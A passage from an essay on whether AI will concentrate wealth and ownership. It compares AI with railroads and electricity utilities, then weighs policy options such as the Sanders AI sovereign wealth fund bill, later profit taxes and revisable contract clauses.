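A more fundamental worry is that AI could remove one of the forces that spread the gains from earlier technologies. In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, Trammell and Ho (2026) consider a world with artificial general intelligence, meaning AI and robots that can do almost any job. They set out an argument that democracy and the welfare state flourished after the industrial revolution partly because employers needed workers. Industry brought literate people together in towns, which made it easier to organise and strike.

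Suppose ten workers run the brewer's mill and a strike stops £10 of business a week. The brewer would give up almost £10 a week to get them back. If new machinery keeps nine-tenths of the mill going without them, a strike costs the brewer only £1 a week, so the workers can't win more than that.

Trammell and Ho use a deliberately extreme proposal to illustrate what workers would lose. Each citizen would get some machinery and a switch that turns it off. They note that this would be very dangerous if governments did it badly. Milder schemes give people less control. A cash income leaves them with only their votes, while a public wealth fund or personal shareholdings also give them some say as owners.

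They also think the worry may be too fatalistic. Every rich country makes large payments to people whose labour has little market value, including the elderly, the disabled and the destitute. The rich keep paying because each of them supports a legal system that punishes the others for cheating. This is a reasonable reply, but pensioners vote in large numbers and most used to work, so their pensions are weak evidence of how a society would treat a majority with no economic leverage.

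In the past, workers' bargaining power usually helped to spread gains. Labour was scarce in American industry in the 1920s and in both world wars, and wages rose or pay gaps narrowed. If AI replaced most workers, they would probably lose this way of changing early arrangements.

People might still be able to change these arrangements without relying mainly on strikes. Farmers and merchants led the campaign for railroad price limits, and ruined investors turned against the electricity holding companies. Neither group relied mainly on strikes. An AI economy would still have customers, voters and disappointed investors, although they might have less power if AI had also made them poorer.

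### Suppliers that compete with their customers

Kshirsagar gives two reasons why AI companies might keep more of the gains than railroads and utilities did. One is that the large cloud companies can get around all three limits on earlier owners. No regulator caps the rates they charge for use. They can see which of their customers' products are succeeding. And because they already sell office software and other applications, they can enter a customer's business far more easily than a railroad could take up farming.

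Kshirsagar describes a company that builds a product on someone else's AI model as "renting cognition", because the model does the reasoning. Netflix, by contrast, rented Amazon's servers but ran its own software on them.

Anthropic, one of these customers, describes much the same problem in its prospectus, warning that Amazon, Google and Microsoft are at once its investors, customers, distributors and competitors. About 44 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came through their online marketplaces, up from 11 percent in 2023, and selling there lets them see its prices. It has also promised to spend at least $121 billion with Google by 2033 and $110 billion with Amazon by 2036, whether or not it uses the computing power.

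The pricing argument is the weakest part of Kshirsagar's case. A charge per unit of text is closer to the Harts' penny a sack than to their tenth of the flour. A customer who finds a more valuable use for the same model therefore keeps the extra value. American railroads also kept only a small share of the gains in 1890, before regulation was effective, probably because they had competitors. AI companies could raise prices only if their customers had no alternative.

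The ability to see and copy is more worrying, and railroads are a closer precedent for it than farming. Railroads in Pennsylvania owned much of the anthracite coalfield and also carried coal for the independent mines that competed with them. In 1906 Congress banned railroads from carrying most goods they had produced themselves. Three years later the Supreme Court weakened the ban by letting them own shares in coal companies. It did not order the breakup of one of the largest combinations until 1920. Owning both the network and a business that depended on it made the arrangement slower to reverse, as it has so far with Google's advertising tools.

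### Chips that lose their value

Kshirsagar's other reason is that newcomers could not build a business on cheap equipment left over from a crash. Railway track and power stations lasted for decades, and much of the fibre-optic cable from the 1990s is still in use. But Kshirsagar estimates that AI chips have useful lives of one to three years, because heavy use wears them out and better ones replace them.

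Buyers who pick up assets after a crash get a smaller discount per year of use if the assets are short-lived. Suppose investors spend £1 million, a crash comes two years later, and buyers then pay £200,000 for the assets. A railway with a 30-year life has 28 years left, so the buyers pay about £7,000 per year of use, 79 percent less than the £33,000 for a new line. Chips with a three-year life have one year left, so the buyers pay £200,000 for that year, 40 percent less than the £333,000 for new chips. Newer chips would also do more work for the same electricity. If chips last six years, the discount is 70 percent.

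Large cloud companies have usually spread the cost of their servers over five or six years in their accounts, so Kshirsagar's estimate may be too short. The buildings and power connections also outlast the chips. Short chip lives burden established companies as well as newcomers, since both have to replace their chips. A railroad's rivals faced a line that its owners had already paid for, whereas a rich newcomer to AI can buy the same new chips as everyone else.

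Wheeler thinks a bust would strengthen the dominant firms unless regulators act first, much as the crash of 1873 delayed railroad reform by strengthening a few financiers. The crash of 1929 had the opposite effect in electricity because it ruined the holding companies that dominated the industry. The effect of a crash therefore depends on which firms go bankrupt. In AI, the cloud companies with large incomes from other businesses are the most likely to survive, so the crash of 1873 is the better guide.

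A bust could still become a wider political crisis. Herbst cites a Federal Reserve report that puts the largest American banks' exposure to technology companies, data-centre developers and related borrowers at close to $1 trillion.

### Open models and falling costs

The best evidence against rapid hardening is how quickly other companies can match the leaders. Open-weight models are those whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) calculated that the best one, Kimi K3.1 Pro from China, was about three months behind the best public closed models. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) found a larger gap in cybersecurity.

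Kshirsagar sees open models as the main counterweight to the cloud companies. Open models might also outlast a crash, since a downloaded model does not wear out.

The cost of reaching a given benchmark score is also falling, by about 13-fold a year according to Epoch AI's estimate in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026). At that rate, a task that costs $100 today would cost about $7.70 in a year and 59 cents in two years, with the cost halving roughly every three months. By Nordhaus's estimate, profits on an average American innovation take about three years to halve.

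The closest precedent is the web. Its open standards helped newcomers overtake the first internet companies, but a few of those newcomers still built closed services. Open models could similarly spread the benefits of AI among users without spreading ownership of the most profitable part of the industry. Customers may also prefer to pay for the newest model, in which case the leaders would replace the income they lose on last year's capabilities with income from this year's.

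### Rival laboratories

Competition among the laboratories gives customers some protection now, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google sell broadly similar products and an unhappy customer can often switch. Competing railroad lines held down rates in much the same way, and Chicago's early electricity suppliers also competed for customers.

Neither kind of competition lasted. Bankers combined the railroads after two panics, and Insull bought out his Chicago rivals within about 15 years. Competition kept prices down while it lasted but did little to stop ownership from becoming concentrated later. The AI laboratories are also less independent than they look, because they share several large investors. But unlike the early railroads and electricity suppliers, Google, Microsoft and Amazon are rich enough to keep competing for years after weaker companies have failed.

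Investors seem to expect very large profits. Gerry Tsoukalas, a management professor at Oxford, told Cameron that Anthropic now has to grow enough to justify a valuation that "assumes it wins at absolutely everything". If rivals keep copying each other and most of the gains go to users, that valuation is too high.

### The assets that a copied model still needs

Open models and falling costs may not keep the AI industry competitive. The economists Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj argue in *Old Moats for New Models* that it won't stay competitive, even though it is hard to keep rivals from learning how to build good AI. They draw on the economist David Teece, who argued in 1986 that profits from an easily copied invention tend to go to whoever controls the other things needed to sell it. For example, the British company EMI invented the CT scanner in the early 1970s but lost the market to firms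 such as General Electric, which already had sales and service networks in hospitals.

Azoulay and colleagues list six such complementary assets in AI:

- computing power for training
- systems for running models for many users at once
- safety and governance procedures
- benchmarks for measuring performance
- private training data
- the data a company collects as people use its model

They expect the companies that control these assets to confine newcomers to building applications, as Apple and Google do with smartphone apps. In aerospace, disk drives and personal computers, a few firms often stayed dominant despite falling costs and widely shared technology.

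Insull delayed competition in Chicago by holding an exclusive right to buy generating equipment. Rivals grew where regulators forced owners to share a necessary input, as BT had to share its telephone lines.

Azoulay and colleagues' 2024 prediction has held up only partly. OpenAI and Anthropic were not confined to applications, and their models are now among the best in the world. But instead of shutting them out, the owners of complementary assets supplied computing power in exchange for large stakes and spending commitments. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's total commitments at roughly $800 billion.

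The three economists also thought that the best hope for open AI models might be a "rogue" technology giant, and they had Meta in mind, that gave models away to hurt its rivals. By late 2026 the strongest American open model came from Amazon and the strongest overall from a Chinese company, so that hope no longer rests on one firm. But running a downloaded model still takes chips and electricity, which most people will rent from the same few cloud companies.

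### What to watch by about 2030

Each argument implies something that people could observe in the next few years.

| Argument | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Fast progress hardens ownership | The same leaders stay ahead while laws aimed at them are still in court | The leaders change places, as in search between 1998 and 2008 |
| AI removes workers' bargaining power | Workers' share of national income falls for several years in countries that use AI heavily | The share holds, or it falls while public transfers grow |
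| Suppliers take their customers' gains | AI and cloud companies enter their customers' trades and win business from them | Profits and wages rise mainly at companies that use AI |
| Short-lived chips help incumbents in a crash | Survivors buy failed rivals, and old chips sell for almost nothing | New companies start up on cheap second-hand equipment |
| Open models limit owners' power | The gap stays under a year, and many businesses run open models themselves | The gap widens to two years or more, or the main developers stop publishing |
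| Falling costs benefit users | Prices fall about as fast as costs | Prices hold while profit margins grow |
| Rival laboratories keep the market open | At least three independent companies stay near the front | Laboratories merge, or their shared investors gain votes |
| Complementary assets decide who wins | New laboratories can get computing power only by giving up large stakes | Laboratories without a cloud partner reach the front |

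The gap between open and closed models is the easiest measure to follow, because anyone can test a published model, but it leaves out the models that laboratories keep for their own use. Workers' share of income is the most important measure and probably the slowest to show a clear trend. Historians still disagree about how it moved in Britain two centuries ago, and a few years of decline could reflect an ordinary recession. If Huang and Manning are right, workers would already have lost much of their power to respond by the time the figures were convincing.

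## When to act: early rules, later correction and clauses that allow revision

Governments may lose the chance to respond to AI's effects if they wait for convincing figures, but if they act sooner they have to guess what to prevent. The British scholar David Collingridge described this dilemma in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. While a technology is young, people can change it cheaply but don't know which changes it needs. Once its harms are obvious, so many people and businesses depend on it that changing it is slow and expensive.

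Collingridge gave the motor car as an example. In the 1900s a British royal commission thought the car's worst problem was the dust it raised on untarred roads. The commission could have recommended almost any rules for the few cars then in use, but its members could not foresee smog, or suburbs where nobody could manage without a car.

Sharing ownership takes less foresight than regulating a technology's effects. A government that had owned a tenth of every carmaker would have received some of the profits without predicting smog. But it would still have had to guess which businesses would profit, because much of the gain from cars went to oil companies and owners of suburban land.

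### A decision with invented numbers

Suppose a government can prevent a harmful concentration of ownership now at a cost of 1. If it waits, there is a 30 percent chance that it will need to correct the concentration later at a cost of 5. Waiting costs 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 on average, so acting now is better.

Now suppose the early measure has only a 50 percent chance of working, because the government has to guess how the industry will develop. The measure then saves an average of 0.75 and still costs 1, so waiting is better. In general, acting now is better if

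chance that the measure works × chance of needing a correction × cost of late correction > cost of acting now

With the other numbers unchanged, the measure has to work at least two-thirds of the time to be worth adopting.

This example assumes that a late correction always succeeds, which Huang and Manning doubt. Suppose that one late attempt in five fails, and that each failure adds a loss of 20 for the country. The average loss from waiting is then 0.3 × (5 + 0.2 × 20) = 2.7. A measure that works half the time prevents 1.35 of that loss, so acting now is better again. Two people who agree on every other number could still disagree about when to act if they have different estimates of how often late reforms fail.

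History is a better guide to some of these numbers than to others.

| Number in the example | What the historical cases suggest |
|---|---|
| Cost of a late correction | Low for prices and high for ownership. Congress limited railroad rates in 1906 without paying the owners, while Britain paid them over £900 million in 1948. The cost should also include what people lose while they wait. |
| Chance that a late correction fails | Long delays were common. Some failures were permanent, as for the English commoners. |
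| Chance that an early measure works | Mixed. Britain's penny train fares of 1844 worked within months, but the state never used the purchase option in the same act. |
| Chance of needing a correction | Little help, because people remember these cases partly for the fights over them. |
| Cost of acting now | Very little help. It depends mainly on how much a measure would discourage investment in AI. |

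### Sharing ownership early

Two proposals from 2026 would give Americans a share in AI companies before anyone knows how large the profits will be. On 6 April OpenAI suggested a public wealth fund, along with faster safety nets and a quicker expansion of the electricity grid, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026). The fund would give every citizen, including those who own no shares, a stake in AI-driven growth.

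OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) calls its ideas "early and exploratory". A progress.org wiki entry on the document, *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), notes that OpenAI did not specify the size of its proposed fund, where the money would come from or who would run it. By July, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was suggesting that leading AI companies each give the US government 5 percent of their shares, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Moon's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (2026).

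Senator Bernie Sanders went much further in a bill introduced in the U.S. Senate on 18 June. The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* would give a national fund half the shares of any company that takes in more than $200 million a year from AI data centres, AI computing equipment, large AI models or advanced robotics. The company would issue new shares to the fund. If it had 100 shares, it would issue another 100, and someone who had owned a tenth of the company would own a twentieth. The fund would receive half of every class of share, so founders whose shares carry extra votes would also lose half their share of the votes.

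A commission of seven would run the fund and appoint directors to the companies' boards. Companies with other businesses would have 90 days to separate them from their AI operations. By comparison, breaking up the electricity holding companies took more than a decade.

*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* (Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, 2026) describes the measure as a one-time tax. But whenever a company issued more shares, even to pay its staff, it would have to give the fund an equal number.

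Suppose the fund owns half of a company worth $200 billion, and the company raises $20 billion from a new investor. The company is now worth $220 billion, and the fund's half is worth $110 billion. The new investor has $20 billion, which leaves the earlier private shareholders with $90 billion, down from $100 billion. Every dollar raised therefore costs them 50 cents, which is a serious burden in an industry that raises as much money as AI does.

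The bill would let Congress spend 5 percent of the fund's value each year on direct payments and public services. If the fund were worth $7 trillion, that would be $350 billion, or about $1,000 per person. A fund that owned 5 percent of the same companies, as Altman suggested, could pay about $100 per person. Either fund would need cash, and most AI companies pay small dividends or none. The bill does not require the fund to sell shares, but without sales it would often have too little cash to make the payments.

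In mid-August, BillTrack50 still listed one sponsor for the bill and no action since the Senate referred it to the Finance Committee in June. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) called passage by a Republican Congress unlikely. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026), published at the end of August, noted that companies or their shareholders might challenge such a law as unconstitutional. If Congress does not pass the bill before its term ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to introduce it again.

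Public support for a stock transfer is much stronger than support in Congress. In a June survey cited in Schena's *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers* (2026), about seven in ten Americans favoured transferring half the companies' stock. President Trump also wants the government to own part of the industry, but through voluntary deals, according to Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026). The White House had released no details by July.

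Law professors Bearer-Friend and Polcz, whose proposal was the basis for the bill, explain in *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left* why its supporters prefer a law to voluntary deals. They think private deals could end the current opportunity to pass a law. They fear that companies would offer non-voting shares in return for lighter regulation, and that a later president could cancel the deals. Congress could repeal a law too, as it did with the 1935 act against utility holding companies, but it would have to do so in public.

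A tax paid in shares also avoids an initial dispute over what each company is worth. The profit-sharing rule that Congress imposed on railroads in 1920 failed largely because officials and companies could not agree on each railroad's value. Under the Sanders bill, the fund would receive half of each company whatever its value.

### A government that profits from the industry it regulates

A common objection to public shareholding is that it would give the state an interest in the companies' profits. In *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026), Nathan Sanders (not the senator) and the security expert Bruce Schneier predict that a government with AI shares would loosen regulations, hold back competitors and encourage careless uses of AI. They think AI billionaires are open to public shareholding because these billionaires expect to gain more from friendly policies than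 they would lose in shares.

The US government already has some of this interest because it collects 21 percent of most corporate profits in tax, so it gains $21 when a company earns an extra $100. If it also owned half the company, it would have a claim on half of the remaining $79, and its total gain would nearly triple to $60.50.

The objection therefore applies to any tax on profits, though less strongly. Sanders and Schneier cite Norway as a warning because they think its dependence on oil companies has held back its climate policy. But Norway also taxes oil profits heavily, so its government would depend on oil even if it owned no shares.

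Some would rather tax data centres' energy use or the text that AI models process, and spend public money on AI models run by public institutions, such as the Swiss model Apertus. A tax on use would give the government no reason to protect high prices, although the government would still gain when people used more AI.

In *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, Wilkins and Tucker (2026) argue that critics of government stakes overlook the civic benefits. This argument is more persuasive if the public's representatives vote its shares. A fund that only collected dividends would share the companies' interest in profit but have little influence over how they earned it.

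The American frontier is the best historical support for sharing ownership early, because some effects of concentrated landholding there have lasted into modern times even though owners were always free to sell.

The Social Security Act of 1935 included an early financing plan that did not last. It called for a large reserve funded by payroll taxes, and policymakers debated investing the money in private companies. The Hoover Institution recounts that Senator Arthur Vandenberg, a Republican who supported Social Security, feared this would give Washington too much power over business. Congress limited the reserve to government securities and largely abandoned the plan for a large reserve within four years.

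An early public fund can disappear before it is firmly established. The Social Security reserve had few people to defend it, because monthly pensions did not begin until 1940. Alaska's oil fund has lasted since 1976, perhaps partly because it has sent residents a payment every year since 1982. A fund for AI might be safer if it paid people even a small amount early on.

### Waiting and taxing later

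Critics of the Sanders bill rarely name a date by which they would tax AI, but their objections mostly favour waiting. *An End to AI Competition?*, from the American Action Forum, a free-market think tank, warns that government-appointed directors would bring political aims into boardrooms. Companies could use those directors to lobby for rules that keep out new competitors.

The American Action Forum also objects to one owner holding shares in every rival. It overstates the law when it calls common ownership "generally illegal", because the rule it cites stops one person from being a director of two competing firms, not from owning shares in both. Amazon, for example, already owns part of both OpenAI and Anthropic. The Forum's practical concern is better founded, because the commission's representatives on every board would have to pursue the same goals, even though the bill forbids the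 commission to coordinate competitors.

The Hoover Institution's main economic objection is that a large transfer would discourage new companies. Suppose an investor puts $1 million into a new AI company that has a one-in-ten chance of making the stake worth $20 million and will otherwise fail. The stake is worth $2 million on average. If the government takes half of every company that succeeds, the average falls to $1 million, and the investor has no reason to take the risk. If it takes 5 percent, the average is still $1.9 million. The objection is therefore strong against a 50 percent tax but weak against Altman's figure.

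A moderate tax on profits discourages investment less, and a government that waits will know better which companies to tax. But the profits may arrive too late to help the first people who lose work.

Jackson and Kanik (2026), in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, examine this problem in a model with three groups of workers. AI can replace the first group, which includes customer-service staff and some programmers, so its wages fall as AI improves and gets cheaper. The second group, which includes engineers, helps build AI, and its wages rise faster than the economy grows. The third group, which includes doctors and teachers, uses AI without building it or losing work to it, and its wages keep pace with the economy.

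Jackson and Kanik then ask how a government could keep the first group of workers as well off as before AI. If one company has a monopoly on AI, its profits at first grow more slowly than those workers' losses. Even a tax on all the profits would not cover the losses, so the government would also have to tax the engineers. Later the profits overtake the losses, and a profit tax alone is enough.

To illustrate the change with invented figures, suppose workers who compete with AI lose $10 billion a year while the monopoly earns $4 billion. If the government took all of that profit to cover their losses, it would still need $6 billion from the engineers. Some years later, the workers lose $20 billion and the monopoly earns $60 billion, so a tax of one-third is enough. If the government kept the first policy, it would take the whole profit and tax the engineers unnecessarily. But the one-third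 tax would have raised only $1.3 billion at the start, when workers needed $10 billion.

The right tax also depends on the government's goal. If AI is competitive and the government only wants to keep workers from becoming poorer, the tax on engineers first rises and then falls. If the government wants everyone to share equally in the gains, the tax has to keep rising.

The model's stages depend on how productive AI is, so a government can't match them to calendar years. The model also assumes that taxes on wages do not make people work less, and it leaves out politics. If Huang and Manning are right about owners' power, a profit tax could become large enough to help at about the time it became impossible to pass.

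Shares might partly solve the timing problem. Investors pay for profits they expect years from now, so a public fund could sell some shares to support workers before most of the profits existed. A profit tax can't raise money that early unless the government borrows against future revenue. But by selling early, the public would give up part of any later gains.

Britain's estate duty is the best precedent for using tax to correct concentrated ownership later, because its top rate rose steeply while the richest 1 percent's share of wealth was falling. But two world wars helped make such rates acceptable. Britain introduced the 1997 windfall tax on privatised utilities in peacetime, though much of it fell on the companies' later owners. A tax on AI companies would avoid that problem only while the early owners still hold most of their shares.

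The handloom weavers are the strongest case against waiting, because many of them were ruined before wages rose generally. A government that plans to tax AI owners later therefore still needs a way to pay for help now.

### Keeping the terms revisable

A government can also act early by making later changes cheaper. Collingridge favoured decisions that people could correct at low cost. In the invented example, suppose that adding a clause now costs 0.2 and cuts the cost of a late correction from 5 to 2. The average cost is then 0.2 + 0.3 × 2 = 0.8, which is less than the cost of waiting or of an early measure that is certain to work. Even if the clause proves useless half the time, the average cost is 1.25, compared with 1.5 for waiting.

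Whether a clause works depends heavily on its details. A purchase option, for example, is valuable only if it fixes a favourable price in advance. Britain's 1844 option to buy railways did not, because the price rose with a line's profits.

Suppose instead that an AI company worth $100 billion wants public land for a data centre. In return it gives the government the right to buy a tenth of its shares for $10 billion at any time in the next ten years. If the company grows to $500 billion, the government can buy shares worth about $50 billion for $10 billion. If the company shrinks, the government lets the right lapse and loses nothing. The US government received similar rights when it guaranteed loans to the carmaker Chrysler in 1980, and sold them for $311 million three years later.

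The effect of an expiry date depends on whose rights expire. When British train operators' contracts ended, the companies had to leave unless the government agreed to new ones, so delay favoured the public. Delay favours Google in the case of the court order that makes it share search data, because the order will lapse if nobody acts before it expires. Owners can also prepare for the date when a public protection expires, and they have more money for lobbying than their customers do.

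Expiry dates can also discourage investment, as Britain's early limits on electricity companies may have done. This should be less of a problem for AI. A power station needed decades to repay its cost, but AI chips may last only three to six years, so a ten-year data centre permit would leave time to earn back the cost of the chips. The buildings and power connections last longer, so a fair contract would compensate the owner for their remaining value when the permit expires.

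Access rules are often the easiest terms to revise, because changing them doesn't require anyone to buy assets. A government could require cloud companies to rent computing power to independent AI laboratories on the same terms as their own laboratories, much as Britain made BT treat rival broadband providers the same as its own. But access rules can also be easy to remove, as the American rules on net neutrality and line sharing were.

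The best evidence for revisable terms is the return of British passenger trains to public operation. The best evidence against them is the government's 1844 option to buy railways, which it never used. Using the option would have required new money and a new act, while train contracts ended unless ministers renewed them. A clause that allows revision is more likely to work if the change happens automatically.

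The Sanders bill has no expiry date or scheduled review, and its supporters might not want either. Bearer-Friend and Polcz criticise voluntary stakes because a later government could undo them, and the Hoover Institution argues that a fund needs strong protection from politicians who want its money for something else. Canada protects its national pension fund by requiring broad agreement between the federal government and the provinces to change the law behind it.

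A government could protect the fund's assets in this way and still leave other terms open. Jackson and Kanik's results suggest that tax rates and payments should change as AI spreads. A law could tie both to published figures, such as AI companies' profits or the wages of displaced workers, so that they adjust without a new vote. But a poorly chosen threshold can make such a rule useless. The 1844 act's power to cut railway charges also depended on profits, and few companies ever earned enough to trigger it.
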